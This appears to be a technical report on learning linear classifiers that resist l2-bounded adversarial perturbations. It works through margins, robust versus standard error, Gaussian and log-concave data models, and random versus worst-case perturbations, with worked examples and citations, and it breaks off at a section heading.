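# Learning linear classifiers that withstand l2 adversarial perturbations

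## Linear classifiers, margins and small perturbations

A linear classifier gives a point one of two labels depending on which side of a hyperplane the point is on. The perceptron, logistic regression and the support vector machine all produce linear classifiers, but they choose the hyperplane from examples in different ways. In adversarially robust linear classification, an adversary may shift each point a short distance before the classifier labels it. The aim is to find a hyperplane that still gives the right label to as many points as possible.

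Interest in the problem came from image recognition. More than a decade ago, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep neural network mislabel a picture, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, say the problem persists because of the computation needed for adversarial training, the one defence that has held up. Adversarial training fits the model to attacked versions of its training examples. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, but they are simple enough to analyse with exact formulas.

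### The hyperplane and the margin

Let x be a point with d real coordinates and let y, its correct label, be +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a nonzero weight vector w, also with d coordinates, and an offset b. It outputs sign(w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and sign(0) is +1. Computational learning theorists call this classifier a halfspace or a linear threshold function.

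In two dimensions, the hyperplane is a line. For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, which lies at distance 1 from the origin. The vector w is perpendicular to this line and points towards the side labelled +1. The origin has score −5, so it gets the label −1. The points (1, 1) and (3, 4) have scores 2 and 20, so both get the label +1.

The score w·x + b is not itself a distance. Multiply w and b by ten and every score grows tenfold, although the line has not moved and no label has changed. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5, removes this ambiguity: (1, 1) lies 0.4 from the line and (3, 4) lies 4 from it. The margin of a labelled point is this distance with a sign attached,

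y(w·x + b)/‖w‖,

which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. If the correct label of (1, 1) is +1, its margin is 0.4; if the correct label is −1, its margin is −0.4. Some authors call the undivided quantity y(w·x + b) the functional margin and the divided one the geometric margin. "Margin" alone will always mean the geometric one. Without its sign it is the shortest distance a point must travel to reach the boundary, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the local robust radius.

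### What the adversary may do

The perturbation radius is a fixed number ε ≥ 0. The adversary may replace a test point x with x + δ, where δ is any vector with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean or l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The perturbed point can therefore lie anywhere in the ball of radius ε around x.

The earlier point (1, 1) has correct label +1. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can choose δ = (−0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and points straight towards the line. This moves the point to (0.7, 0.6), where the score is −0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong. With ε = 0.3, no δ would have worked, because the line is 0.4 away. The next section shows that the margin also determines in general whether an attack can succeed.

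In the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025), this is an evasion attack, one that modifies inputs to a model already in use. It is also a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For a linear classifier, the relevant knowledge is w and b. The learner first fixes w and b, then a labelled point (x, y) arrives, and the adversary, who knows all four, chooses δ. The adversary cannot change the classifier or its training examples. The setup also assumes that the correct label at x + δ is still y, which is reasonable only while ε is small compared with the separation of the classes. A later section discusses this assumption. Giving the adversary full knowledge is pessimistic, but a guarantee that holds against a fully informed adversary also holds against a less informed one with the same radius.

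The choice of norm affects how much an adversary can change the score with a given budget. The l∞ norm, a common alternative to l2, limits the change to each coordinate separately. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 coordinates, each with weight 0.01, so that ‖w‖ = 1. Lowering every coordinate of the input by 0.01 lowers the score by 1. This change requires an l∞ budget of only 0.01 but an l2 budget of 1. Zhao regards neither norm as a perfect model of human perception, but each makes the adversary's power explicit. A given value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data. Johnson and Rim express their budget as a fraction of the length of the input, whereas ε here is always an absolute radius.

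### Corrupted training data is a separate problem

"Robust learning of halfspaces" has two meanings in the literature, and it is not always clear from a paper's title which one applies. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies the adversary described above, who moves test points. Later that year, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave an algorithm for an adversary who tampers with the training examples. Vasilyan co-wrote both papers.

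In the second problem, an adversary replaces some fraction η of the training examples. The test points are unaltered, and the learner's goal is to misclassify few of them. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) traces this line of work to robust statistics in the 1960s and learning theory in the 1980s, and describes its core question as how large η can be before learning fails. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, 2017) considers a strong version of the model, in which an all-knowing adversary may alter both the points and the labels of a small fraction of the sample.

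η is the fraction of the training data that is contaminated, while ε is the maximum distance an adversary may move each test point. An algorithm can tolerate contaminated training data and still return a hyperplane that lies close to many points. Zhao observes that a defence against one threat need not protect against the other.

The two literatures overlap where labels are noisy. For instance, *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) concerns classifiers that must withstand test-time perturbations when some of the labels are wrong. This noise comes from the data source, not from the adversary who moves the test points.

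### Standard error and robust error

Suppose that labelled points (x, y) come from some probability distribution D. The standard error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an unperturbed point,

err(w, b) = Pr[sign(w·x + b) ≠ y].

The robust 0-1 loss at a single labelled point equals 1 if some perturbation within the radius yields a wrong label, and 0 if none does. Its expected value is the robust error,

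err_ε(w, b) = Pr[sign(w·(x + δ) + b) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

When ε = 0, the robust error equals the standard error. It is never smaller than the standard error, because the adversary can leave the input unchanged, and it never decreases as ε grows.

The gap between standard error and robust error depends on how much of the data lies near the hyperplane. For example, with ten equally likely points, a classifier might mislabel one point far from the boundary and label the other nine correctly, with two of those nine closer to the boundary than ε. Its standard error is then 0.1 and its robust error is 0.3. The boundary mass, which is the probability that a point lies within ε of the decision boundary, is 0.2. Lange and Vasilyan call this quantity the boundary volume, and they use the sum of standard error and boundary mass as an upper bound on the robust error. The bound is exact in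 this example. If the mislabelled point were also within ε of the boundary, the sum would count it twice and equal 0.4, while the robust error would still be 0.3.

Computing the robust error requires finding the worst δ for each point, and linear models are studied mainly because they make this step easy. As δ ranges over the ball, w·δ takes exactly the values between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖, so a search over d dimensions becomes a search over one number. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this to solve the inner maximization over δ exactly at every training step. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the worst-case logistic loss of a linear model under l∞ perturbations in a single line, but use approximate attacks when they train neural networks. Johnson and Rim note that the inner maximum has no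 closed form for deep networks. It is usually approximated by taking K gradient steps on the input, which multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly K and may miss the worst perturbation. Finding the worst perturbation with certainty is computationally hard. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the earlier Reluplex paper with proving that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), is NP-complete. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and random noise on every weight, under a standard complexity assumption. His theorem concerns the hardest networks of this kind, and typical trained ones may be easier. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) accordingly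 treats the linear setting as a tractable framework for analysing deep networks, though theorems about linear classifiers do not automatically apply to deep networks.

### Learning from a sample

Both errors are properties of the distribution D (the population). The learner has only a training sample of n labelled points drawn independently from D, and can measure how often a candidate hyperplane fails on those points. A hyperplane can do well on the sample by luck, and this is more likely when the learner has more freedom in choosing it.

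The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this freedom. It is the largest m for which the classifiers in a class can label some set of m points in all 2^m possible ways. Lines in the plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, and similar obstructions rule out the remaining arrangements. Lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. For any distribution, the number of examples that suffices for sample and population error to agree closely for every classifier in the class at once grows in proportion to the VC dimension. The report later considers whether the adversary increases that number.

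A second obstacle, which would remain even with unlimited data, is that the 0-1 loss is hard to minimise. It jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to w usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show an optimisation method which way to move. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss. With t = y(w·x + b), the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − t) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−t)). At t = 2, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.13; at t = −1, they are 2 and about 1.31. Both functions are convex in w and b, which makes them far easier to minimise. But they depend on the functional margin, so rescaling w and b by the same positive factor can change the loss without changing any predicted label, and the hyperplane with the smallest surrogate loss is not guaranteed to have the smallest error. A surrogate that does guarantee this within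 a given class of classifiers is called calibrated.

### Gaussian classes and the function Φ

Many of the exact results assume normally distributed data. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, is at most t. By symmetry Φ(−t) is also the probability of exceeding t. Three values give a feel for it:

| t | Φ(−t) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.023 |
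| 3 | 0.001 |

The first step outwards cuts the probability by a factor of about seven, and the second by about seventeen, so small changes in distance can have a large effect on error.

In the Gaussian class model, y is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise. Given the label, x has a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The data form two clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ, and π is the expected fraction of the data in the first. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) deals mainly with round clouds, where Σ = σ²I and I is the identity matrix, and scales the data so that σ = 1. Placing the midpoint of the two means at the origin loses no generality, because the offset b can absorb any shift.

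The model suits linear classifiers because a weighted sum of jointly normal coordinates is normal. Within each class, the score w·x + b has mean y(w·μ) + b and variance wᵀΣw in any dimension, so one value of Φ gives the error on that class. For example, let μ = (2, 0) in the plane with Σ = I, and classify by the sign of the first coordinate. Scores in the positive class have mean 2 and variance 1, so a score is negative with probability Φ(−2), about 0.023. The negative class has the same error by symmetry, so the standard error is about 0.023 for every π.

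Assuming a shared covariance is restrictive because it makes the classifier with the lowest standard error linear, whereas classes with different covariances generally require a curved boundary. Sabelli allows each class its own covariance, and Lange and Vasilyan replace the normal distribution with the broader family of light-tailed log-concave distributions. Dobriban and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that normal distributions approximate many datasets well. The bounds based on the VC dimension hold without the Gaussian assumption.

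### Two further symbols

Below, α denotes the tolerated excess robust error, the amount by which a learned classifier's robust error may exceed the lowest attainable. The margin level γ is the margin that a learning problem requires of its points, usually after scaling the data into the unit ball ‖x‖ ≤ 1. Margins matter here because learning a robust halfspace is essentially equivalent to the older problem of learning one with a margin, as *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) points out.

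The perturbation radius has different symbols in different papers. Lange and Vasilyan write r for it and use ε for accuracy, Sabelli writes δ, and Feng and Paudice write c. Below, ε is always the radius.

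## The robust 0-1 loss as a margin condition

Whether an adversary can fool a linear classifier at a labelled point (x, y) depends on which scores are within reach. A perturbation δ changes the score from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ, so the only thing that matters about δ is the number w·δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖w‖.

Both inequalities become equalities when δ has length ε and is parallel to w. More generally, δ = sεw/‖w‖ with s between −1 and 1 changes the score by sε‖w‖. The scores reachable from x therefore fill the interval from w·x + b − ε‖w‖ to w·x + b + ε‖w‖.

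The adversary wants y times the score to be as small as possible. Its lowest reachable value is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖, and the move that produces it is

δ* = −yεw/‖w‖.

If the lowest value is positive, no perturbation works. If it is negative, δ* works. Counting a score of exactly zero as an error for now, the robust 0-1 loss is 1 exactly when

y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖,

or, after division by ‖w‖, when the margin is at most ε.

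For example, let w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1, so that ‖w‖ = 3, and let ε = 1.2. The adversary can change any score by up to ε‖w‖ = 3.6. The point (1, 0, 1), with correct label +1, has score 3 and margin 1. The worst perturbation is (−0.8, 0.4, −0.8), which moves the point to (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), where the score is −0.6, so the robust loss is 1. The point (−1, 1, 0), with correct label −1, has score −4 and margin 1.33. Its worst perturbation is the opposite vector, (0.8, −0.4, 0.8), which raises the score to −0.4. The point is still classified correctly, so the robust loss is 0.

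The worst perturbation depends on the label but not on x. An adversary does as much damage as possible by adding −εw/‖w‖ to every positive point and subtracting it from every negative one. The robust error of a hyperplane is thus its standard 0-1 error on data in which each class has moved a distance ε towards the wrong side, which is why Gaussian data lead to simple formulas in the next section.

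### What follows from the identity

As a function of the margin, the robust loss is the ordinary 0-1 loss shifted right by ε, so it drops from 1 to 0 at ε instead of at zero. Multiplying w and b by a positive constant scales both sides of the condition equally, so the robust loss, like the ordinary one, depends only on the hyperplane and its orientation.

The perturbation also shifts the margin in surrogate losses, but these losses still depend on the scale of w and b. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that if a loss decreases as the functional margin t = y(w·x + b) grows, its worst-case value is the same loss evaluated at t − ε‖w‖. Sabelli notes that if a loss is only known to be convex in the score, as squared error is, the worst case is still at one end of the interval of possible scores, but which end can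 vary. In the previous section's example, the point (1, 1) had score 2 with ‖w‖ = 5. With ε = 0.3, its worst-case hinge loss is 1 − (2 − 1.5) = 0.5. Doubling w and b reduces this to 1 − (4 − 3) = 0, although the hyperplane has not moved and the point was already robust to perturbations of this size.

The max-margin classifier is the hyperplane that maximizes the smallest margin on the training set. Charles and colleagues point out that this makes it the most robust separator of that set. If its smallest margin is γ and an adversary moves every training point by at most ε < γ, the same hyperplane still separates the perturbed points with margin at least γ − ε.

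The identity also splits the robust error exactly. A margin of at most ε is either at most 0, in which case the classifier is wrong already, or between 0 and ε. Apart from ties,

err_ε(w, b) = err(w, b) + Pr[0 < margin ≤ ε].

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the last term the boundary error, and *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the same split for linear classifiers. Unlike the boundary mass, the boundary error leaves out points that are already misclassified, so the split counts no point twice. The previous section's upper bound, standard error plus boundary mass, can exceed the robust error but is at most twice as large. The robust error is at least the standard error, and it is at least the boundary mass because every point within ε of the hyperplane is either already misclassified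 or can be made so.

For many distributions, the boundary mass of a hyperplane is small. If x has a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, its signed distance from any hyperplane is normal with variance 1, so x lies within ε of the hyperplane with probability at most about 0.8ε, whatever d is. Lange and Vasilyan also use a bound proportional to ε for light-tailed log-concave distributions with identity covariance.

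### Ties, offsets and restricted domains

Under the convention sign(0) = +1, a negative point at margin exactly ε is vulnerable, because the adversary can move it onto the hyperplane, where the classifier outputs +1, but a positive point at the same margin is safe. The loss is therefore 1 when margin < ε for positive points and when margin ≤ ε for negative ones. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, count a score of zero as an error for both labels, which gives the single condition used above. When the data have a probability density, a margin of exactly ε has probability zero, so the choice of convention does not matter. It can matter on a finite sample. A support vector machine that separates its training set leaves the nearest points of both classes at the same distance from the hyperplane, and if ε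 equals that distance, the two conventions give different robust training errors.

Many papers drop the offset by appending a constant coordinate 1 to every x and b to w. The adversary cannot change that coordinate, so the right-hand side of the condition is still ε times the length of the original w. Using the length of the extended vector would overstate the adversary's power.

The derivation also assumed that x + δ can be any point. Bao and colleagues prove the identity for inputs in the unit ball, with ‖w‖ = 1 and b = 0, when the adversary must keep x + δ in the ball. The full-length perturbation δ* can leave the ball, but the adversary needs only the shortest perturbation that fools the classifier, which projects x orthogonally onto the hyperplane. The projected point has squared length ‖x‖² − (w·x)² ≤ ‖x‖², so it stays in the ball.

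With an offset, this argument can fail. In the plane, let w = (1, 0) and b = −0.9, and consider the point (0.5, 0.86) with correct label −1. Its margin is 0.4, so an unrestricted adversary with ε = 0.5 succeeds. But the perpendicular move to the decision boundary ends at (0.9, 0.86), outside the unit disc. The nearest point of the decision boundary inside the disc is about 0.58 away, so no permitted perturbation succeeds. On any restricted domain, a margin above ε still guarantees robustness, because restricting the adversary cannot raise the loss, but a point with a smaller margin may also be robust. Image data is a common example of a restricted domain, because pixel intensities are bounded.

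### The same problem under an older name

The identity makes robust learning exactly equivalent to learning with a margin. A halfspace with b = 0 and ‖w‖ = 1 makes a γ-margin error at (x, y) when sign(w·x − yγ) ≠ y, that is, when the score has the wrong sign after a shift of γ against the correct label. According to *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, the robust error of any nonzero w at radius γ equals the γ-margin error of w/‖w‖ for every distribution. The equality also holds for ties because both definitions use sign(0) = +1.

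The normalisation is necessary because the paper defines margin error for every vector of length at most 1. Scaling w down shrinks the scores while γ stays fixed, so a short vector can make more margin errors than its rescaled version. Once w has length 1, setting ε = γ turns any algorithm that finds a halfspace with few margin errors into a robust learner, and hardness results transfer in the same way.

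For perturbations measured in another norm, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz and the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖. The dual of the l_p norm is the l_q norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under l∞, for example, the worst perturbation shifts each coordinate j by −yε·sign(w_j), and the condition becomes y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this condition to compute robust error.

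### Random perturbations are much weaker

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost never close to the worst one. Let δ = εu, where u is a uniformly random unit vector. The score then changes by ε‖w‖ times the component of u along w. The squared components of u along d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. The typical change in score is therefore about ε‖w‖/√d. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, this is a hundredth of the change an adversary can cause with a perturbation of the same length.

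Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned this observation into bounds. For a point at distance m from the hyperplane, let η be the largest length at which a random perturbation changes the label with probability at most τ. That probability is the share of a sphere of radius η around x that lies beyond the hyperplane. The share is at most 2·exp(−dm²/(2η²)) and at least (1 − m²/η²)^d/12. Setting each expression equal to τ and solving for η gives, for 0 < τ < 1/12,

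m√d/√(2 ln(2/τ)) ≤ η ≤ m/√(1 − (12τ)^(1/d)) ≤ m√d/√(1 − 12τ).

All the bounds are proportional to m, so they also hold for averages over the data. With τ = 0.01 and d = 2,500, the first two bounds put η between 15 and 34 times m. In high dimensions, √d times one component of u is nearly standard normal. Since Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01, η/m should be close to √d/2.33, or about 21.

Their experiments agree well with this estimate. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard trained linear support vector machines on two image tasks, with every image scaled to length 1, and measured both distances at τ = 0.01:

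| Task | d | Mean distance to the hyperplane | Mean random length η | Ratio | √d/2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 against 5 | 784 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| Aeroplanes against cars | 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |

The distances to the hyperplane have only one significant digit, so such close agreement is partly luck. Still, random noise almost as long as the image changed the label only about once in a hundred draws, while a well-chosen perturbation at most a tenth as long as the noise was enough to change it on average.

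The protection weakens quickly once the noise is partly adversarial. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, let the adversary choose the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The best direction is the projection of w onto the subspace. This projection has length about √(m/d)‖w‖, so to succeed, a perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the hyperplane. When m is a hundredth of the full dimension d, this factor is only 10.

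Linear regression shows a similar contrast. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers Gaussian inputs and a weaker requirement, under which a predictor may ignore any fixed positive fraction of the possible perturbations. The extra error from this requirement vanishes as d grows, but the extra error from worst-case perturbations does not.

### Margins and the distance between class means

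Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard also bound how far a hyperplane can be from the data on average. Suppose the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. Every point's distance from the hyperplane is then its margin, so the average distance is the mean of y(w·x + b)/‖w‖. The offset cancels because y averages to zero, leaving the component along w of half the difference between the class means. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most half the distance between the means. The bound holds for every error-free hyperplane, whatever the training method.

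When b = 0 and all data lie within distance M of the origin, classification errors raise the bound by 2M times the standard error, because a misclassified point's distance from the decision boundary adds to the average, whereas its negative margin would have lowered it.

An upper bound on the average distance to the hyperplane also gives a lower bound on robust error. If the average is A, then by Markov's inequality at least half of the points lie within 2A of the hyperplane, so the robust error at ε = 2A is at least one half.

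The paper illustrates the limit with square images of d pixels. Each positive image contains one vertical line, and each negative image contains one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the positive class and darker by a in the negative class. Averaged over all line positions, the lines look the same in both classes, so the class means differ only in brightness and are 2a√d apart. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors, and every image has margin a√d, half the distance between the means. No error-free linear classifier has a larger average margin. With a = 0.1/√d, the margin is 0.1 in every dimension, and a faint change in overall brightness flips the classifier's label for every image.

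The theorem is less informative on the two photographic tasks. Half the distance between the class means was about 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the aeroplanes and cars, and the measured average distances were lower, at 0.08 and 0.04. But the classifiers mislabelled 4.8% and 14.5% of their training images. Even in the version without an offset, the error term adds about 0.10 and 0.29, raising the limits to 0.24 and 0.35. The class means give a good indication of how fragile these classifiers are, but the theorem's limits are much looser unless the standard error is close to zero.

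### Why nonlinear classifiers are different

Robust error splits into standard error and boundary error for any score function, as Zhang and colleagues state. For a nonlinear classifier, however, there is no simple way to compute the boundary error. A linear score increases fastest in the same direction at every point, always at rate ‖w‖, so dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the signed distance to the decision boundary.

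The score f(x) = x₁² − x₂² has neither property. Its boundary consists of the two diagonals x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁. At the point (t, 0), with t > 0, the score is t² and the distance to the boundary is t/√2, so doubling the distance quadruples the score. Dividing the score by the local slope, 2t, gives t/2, which is less than the true distance. Following the steepest descent from (t, 0) reaches the boundary at the origin, a distance t away, while the shortest paths to the boundary end at (t/2, t/2) and (t/2, −t/2). For quadratic scores of this type, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard prove only an upper bound on the distance, proportional to the square root of the score.

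A curved boundary can make a classifier more robust than a linear one, or less. For the line images with d = 4, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard give a quadratic classifier that depends on the line's orientation but not on its brightness. Its average distance to the boundary is about 0.71 for every a, compared with 0.1 for the best error-free linear classifier at a = 0.05. Lange and Vasilyan give an example of the opposite effect, a classifier that outputs the sign of a product of many coordinates. With 100 coordinates and standard normal data, the distance to the boundary is the smallest absolute value among the 100, and it is below 0.01 for about 55% of points. For a hyperplane, at most 0.8% of points are that close.

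The gap between random and adversarial perturbations extends to nonlinear classifiers more easily than the margin identity does. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard define the curvature of a boundary as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against it everywhere on either side, so a hyperplane has zero curvature. They prove that the factor √(d/m) still holds approximately when the curvature times the distance to the boundary is below a small constant times m/d. For purely random noise, where m = 1, this condition requires a very flat boundary in high dimensions. Their estimates nevertheless closely matched measurements on several deep networks, which suggests that those networks had nearly flat boundaries close to the data.

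## Robust error under Gaussian data

In the Gaussian class model, the functional margin y(w·x + b) is normal within each class, with mean w·μ + yb and variance wᵀΣw. The robust loss is 1 when this quantity is at most ε‖w‖, so the robust error on each class is a single value of Φ. With b = 0 the two classes have the same error, and

err_ε(w, 0) = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖)/√(wᵀΣw)).

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) states the formula for balanced classes and perturbations in any norm, with the dual norm of w in place of ‖w‖. It credits the formula to an appendix of *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019). When b = 0, the classes need not be balanced, because the positive share π then has no effect.

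Dividing the signal w·μ by ‖w‖ gives the distance from each class mean to the hyperplane. The adversary's budget ε‖w‖ is the most a perturbation can lower the score. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score within a class, or the noise along w. The spread of the data perpendicular to w does not affect the robust error.

When Σ = I, ‖μ‖ = 2 and w points along μ, the formula reduces to Φ(−(2 − ε)). The error is then 2.3% at ε = 0, 6.7% at ε = 0.5 and 15.9% at ε = 1.

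As in the previous section, the robust error of a linear classifier with weights w equals its standard error on shifted classes, with μ replaced by μ − εw/‖w‖. For nonlinear classifiers, Dan and colleagues prove that if μ is shifted by any vector of length at most ε, the standard error on the shifted data is at most the robust error on the original data.

A classifier can have a low standard error and a high robust error. Suppose the first coordinate of x has mean 2y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.5y and standard deviation 0.2. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate has standard error Φ(−2.5), about 0.6%, compared with 2.3% for one that uses only the first. At ε = 0.5, the robust error is 50% for the classifier that uses the second coordinate and 6.7% for the one that uses the first.

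### Offsets and unequal classes

An offset b helps one class and hurts the other by the same amount. Writing σ_w for √(wᵀΣw), the general formula is

err_ε(w, b) = πΦ(−(w·μ + b − ε‖w‖)/σ_w) + (1 − π)Φ(−(w·μ − b − ε‖w‖)/σ_w).

Dobriban and colleagues derive the robust error for Σ = I and ‖w‖ = 1. In one of their examples, ‖μ‖ = 1, 20% of the data are positive, and ε = 0.5. With w along μ and an offset b = −0.7, which favours the more common negative class, the errors are as follows.

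| Class | Share | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20% | 38.2% | 57.9% |
| Negative | 80% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Both | 100% | 11.2% | 20.8% |

The attack raises the error rate on the rare class above one half. A classifier that ignored x and always output −1 would have a robust error of 20%, slightly less than this classifier's. A later section covers the choice of w and b that minimises the robust error.

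### Small errors grow by the largest factor

Let t = w·μ/σ_w be the signal measured in units of noise, and let a = ε‖w‖/σ_w be the budget in the same units. With b = 0, the attack raises the error from Φ(−t) to Φ(−(t − a)). For large t, Φ(−t) is approximately e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)), so as long as t − a is also large, the error grows by a factor of about

(t/(t − a)) · e^(ta − a²/2).

The exponent contains the product ta, so a given budget multiplies the error by more when the signal is stronger. With a = 0.5, the exact values are:

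| t | Standard error | Robust error | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.00023 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 0.0000000010 | 0.000000019 | 19 |

The order is reversed in absolute terms. The attack adds 15 percentage points to the error in the first row and almost nothing in the last. Well-separated classes are therefore more fragile when measured by the ratio of the errors, but less fragile when measured by the difference.

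Dan and colleagues work out what the ratio implies for the best classifier when Σ = I. In this case ta equals ε‖μ‖, so a radius of order 1/‖μ‖ increases the error by at most a constant factor. A radius of order (log d)/‖μ‖ can increase it by a factor that grows as a power of d, provided ‖μ‖ is at least of order log d.

The approximation breaks down as ε approaches the signal. At ε = w·μ/‖w‖, the adversary can move each class mean onto the hyperplane, and the robust error is one half. At larger radii, the adversary can push most of each class onto the wrong side. With ‖μ‖ = 2 as before, the error is 50% at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3. A constant classifier has a robust error of one half on balanced classes, so the hyperplane is no better than a constant classifier once ε reaches w·μ/‖w‖. Theorems about the model usually exclude this case. For example, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers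 Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) requires the radius to be smaller than ‖μ‖, so that the adversary cannot cancel the mean signal completely.

### Gaussian inputs labelled by a halfspace

Work on learning halfspaces often uses a different Gaussian model, in which x is standard normal and an unknown halfspace determines its label. The data then form one cloud instead of two and are densest around the origin.

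The signed distance from x to a hyperplane through the origin is a standard normal variable, so the boundary mass is

Pr[|w·x|/‖w‖ ≤ ε] = 2Φ(ε) − 1.

The standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), about 0.4, which gives the previous section's bound of 0.8ε. For a hyperplane through the origin, the exact boundary mass is 8.0% at ε = 0.1, 38% at ε = 0.5 and 68% at ε = 1. A hyperplane at distance h from the origin has a smaller boundary mass, Φ(h + ε) − Φ(h − ε), which is 1.1% for h = 2 and ε = 0.1.

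All hyperplanes through the origin have the same boundary mass, so a learner restricted to them can reduce its robust error only by reducing its standard error. If neither halfspace has an offset and the learned w makes an angle of θ degrees with the weight vector that generated the labels, the standard error is θ/180, or 5% at 9 degrees. At that angle and ε = 0.1, the robust error is between 8.0%, the boundary mass, and 13.0%, the sum of the boundary mass and the standard error.

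The halfspace that generated the labels has zero standard error, but its robust error initially rises by almost 0.8 per unit of ε. In the class model with ‖μ‖ = 2, the initial rate is only 0.054 because few points lie midway between the clouds. The steeper rate is partly due to how the model defines an error, since any perturbation that changes the labelling halfspace's prediction also moves x to a point where the correct label is different. The next section discusses this problem.

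### Log-concave inputs

A bound proportional to ε requires a much weaker assumption than normality. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) notes that examples include normal distributions, logistic distributions, and the uniform distribution on any convex set. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero and covariance I.

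Every projection of an isotropic log-concave distribution onto a subspace is also isotropic and log-concave, a property used in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013). The one-dimensional variable w·x/‖w‖ therefore has such a distribution. A lemma in *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise* (2020) bounds the probability that such a variable lies in an interval [a, b] by b − a. The points within ε of a hyperplane with normal vector w project onto an interval of length 2ε, so the boundary mass is at most 2ε for any offset and in any dimension.

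The constant in the O(ε) bound depends on the distribution. For small ε and a hyperplane through the mean, the boundary mass is about 0.58ε when the projection is uniform, 0.8ε when it is normal and 1.4ε when it is Laplace, with a density that falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak. Lange and Vasilyan use the O(ε) bound as the standard of robustness for their learning algorithm, discussed later. The bound holds without the algorithm's requirement that the tails be as light as those of a normal distribution.

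Without isotropy, the bound again depends on how much the data vary along w. If w·x/‖w‖ has standard deviation σ, the bound becomes 2ε/σ, which is useless when the data barely vary in that direction. Discarding data weakens the bound less. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) uses the fact that restricting the distribution to a convex region of probability a₀ raises the density along any direction by a factor of at most 1/a₀. For instance, keeping only the half of the data closest to the origin raises the bound from 2ε to at most 4ε.

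### How dimension enters

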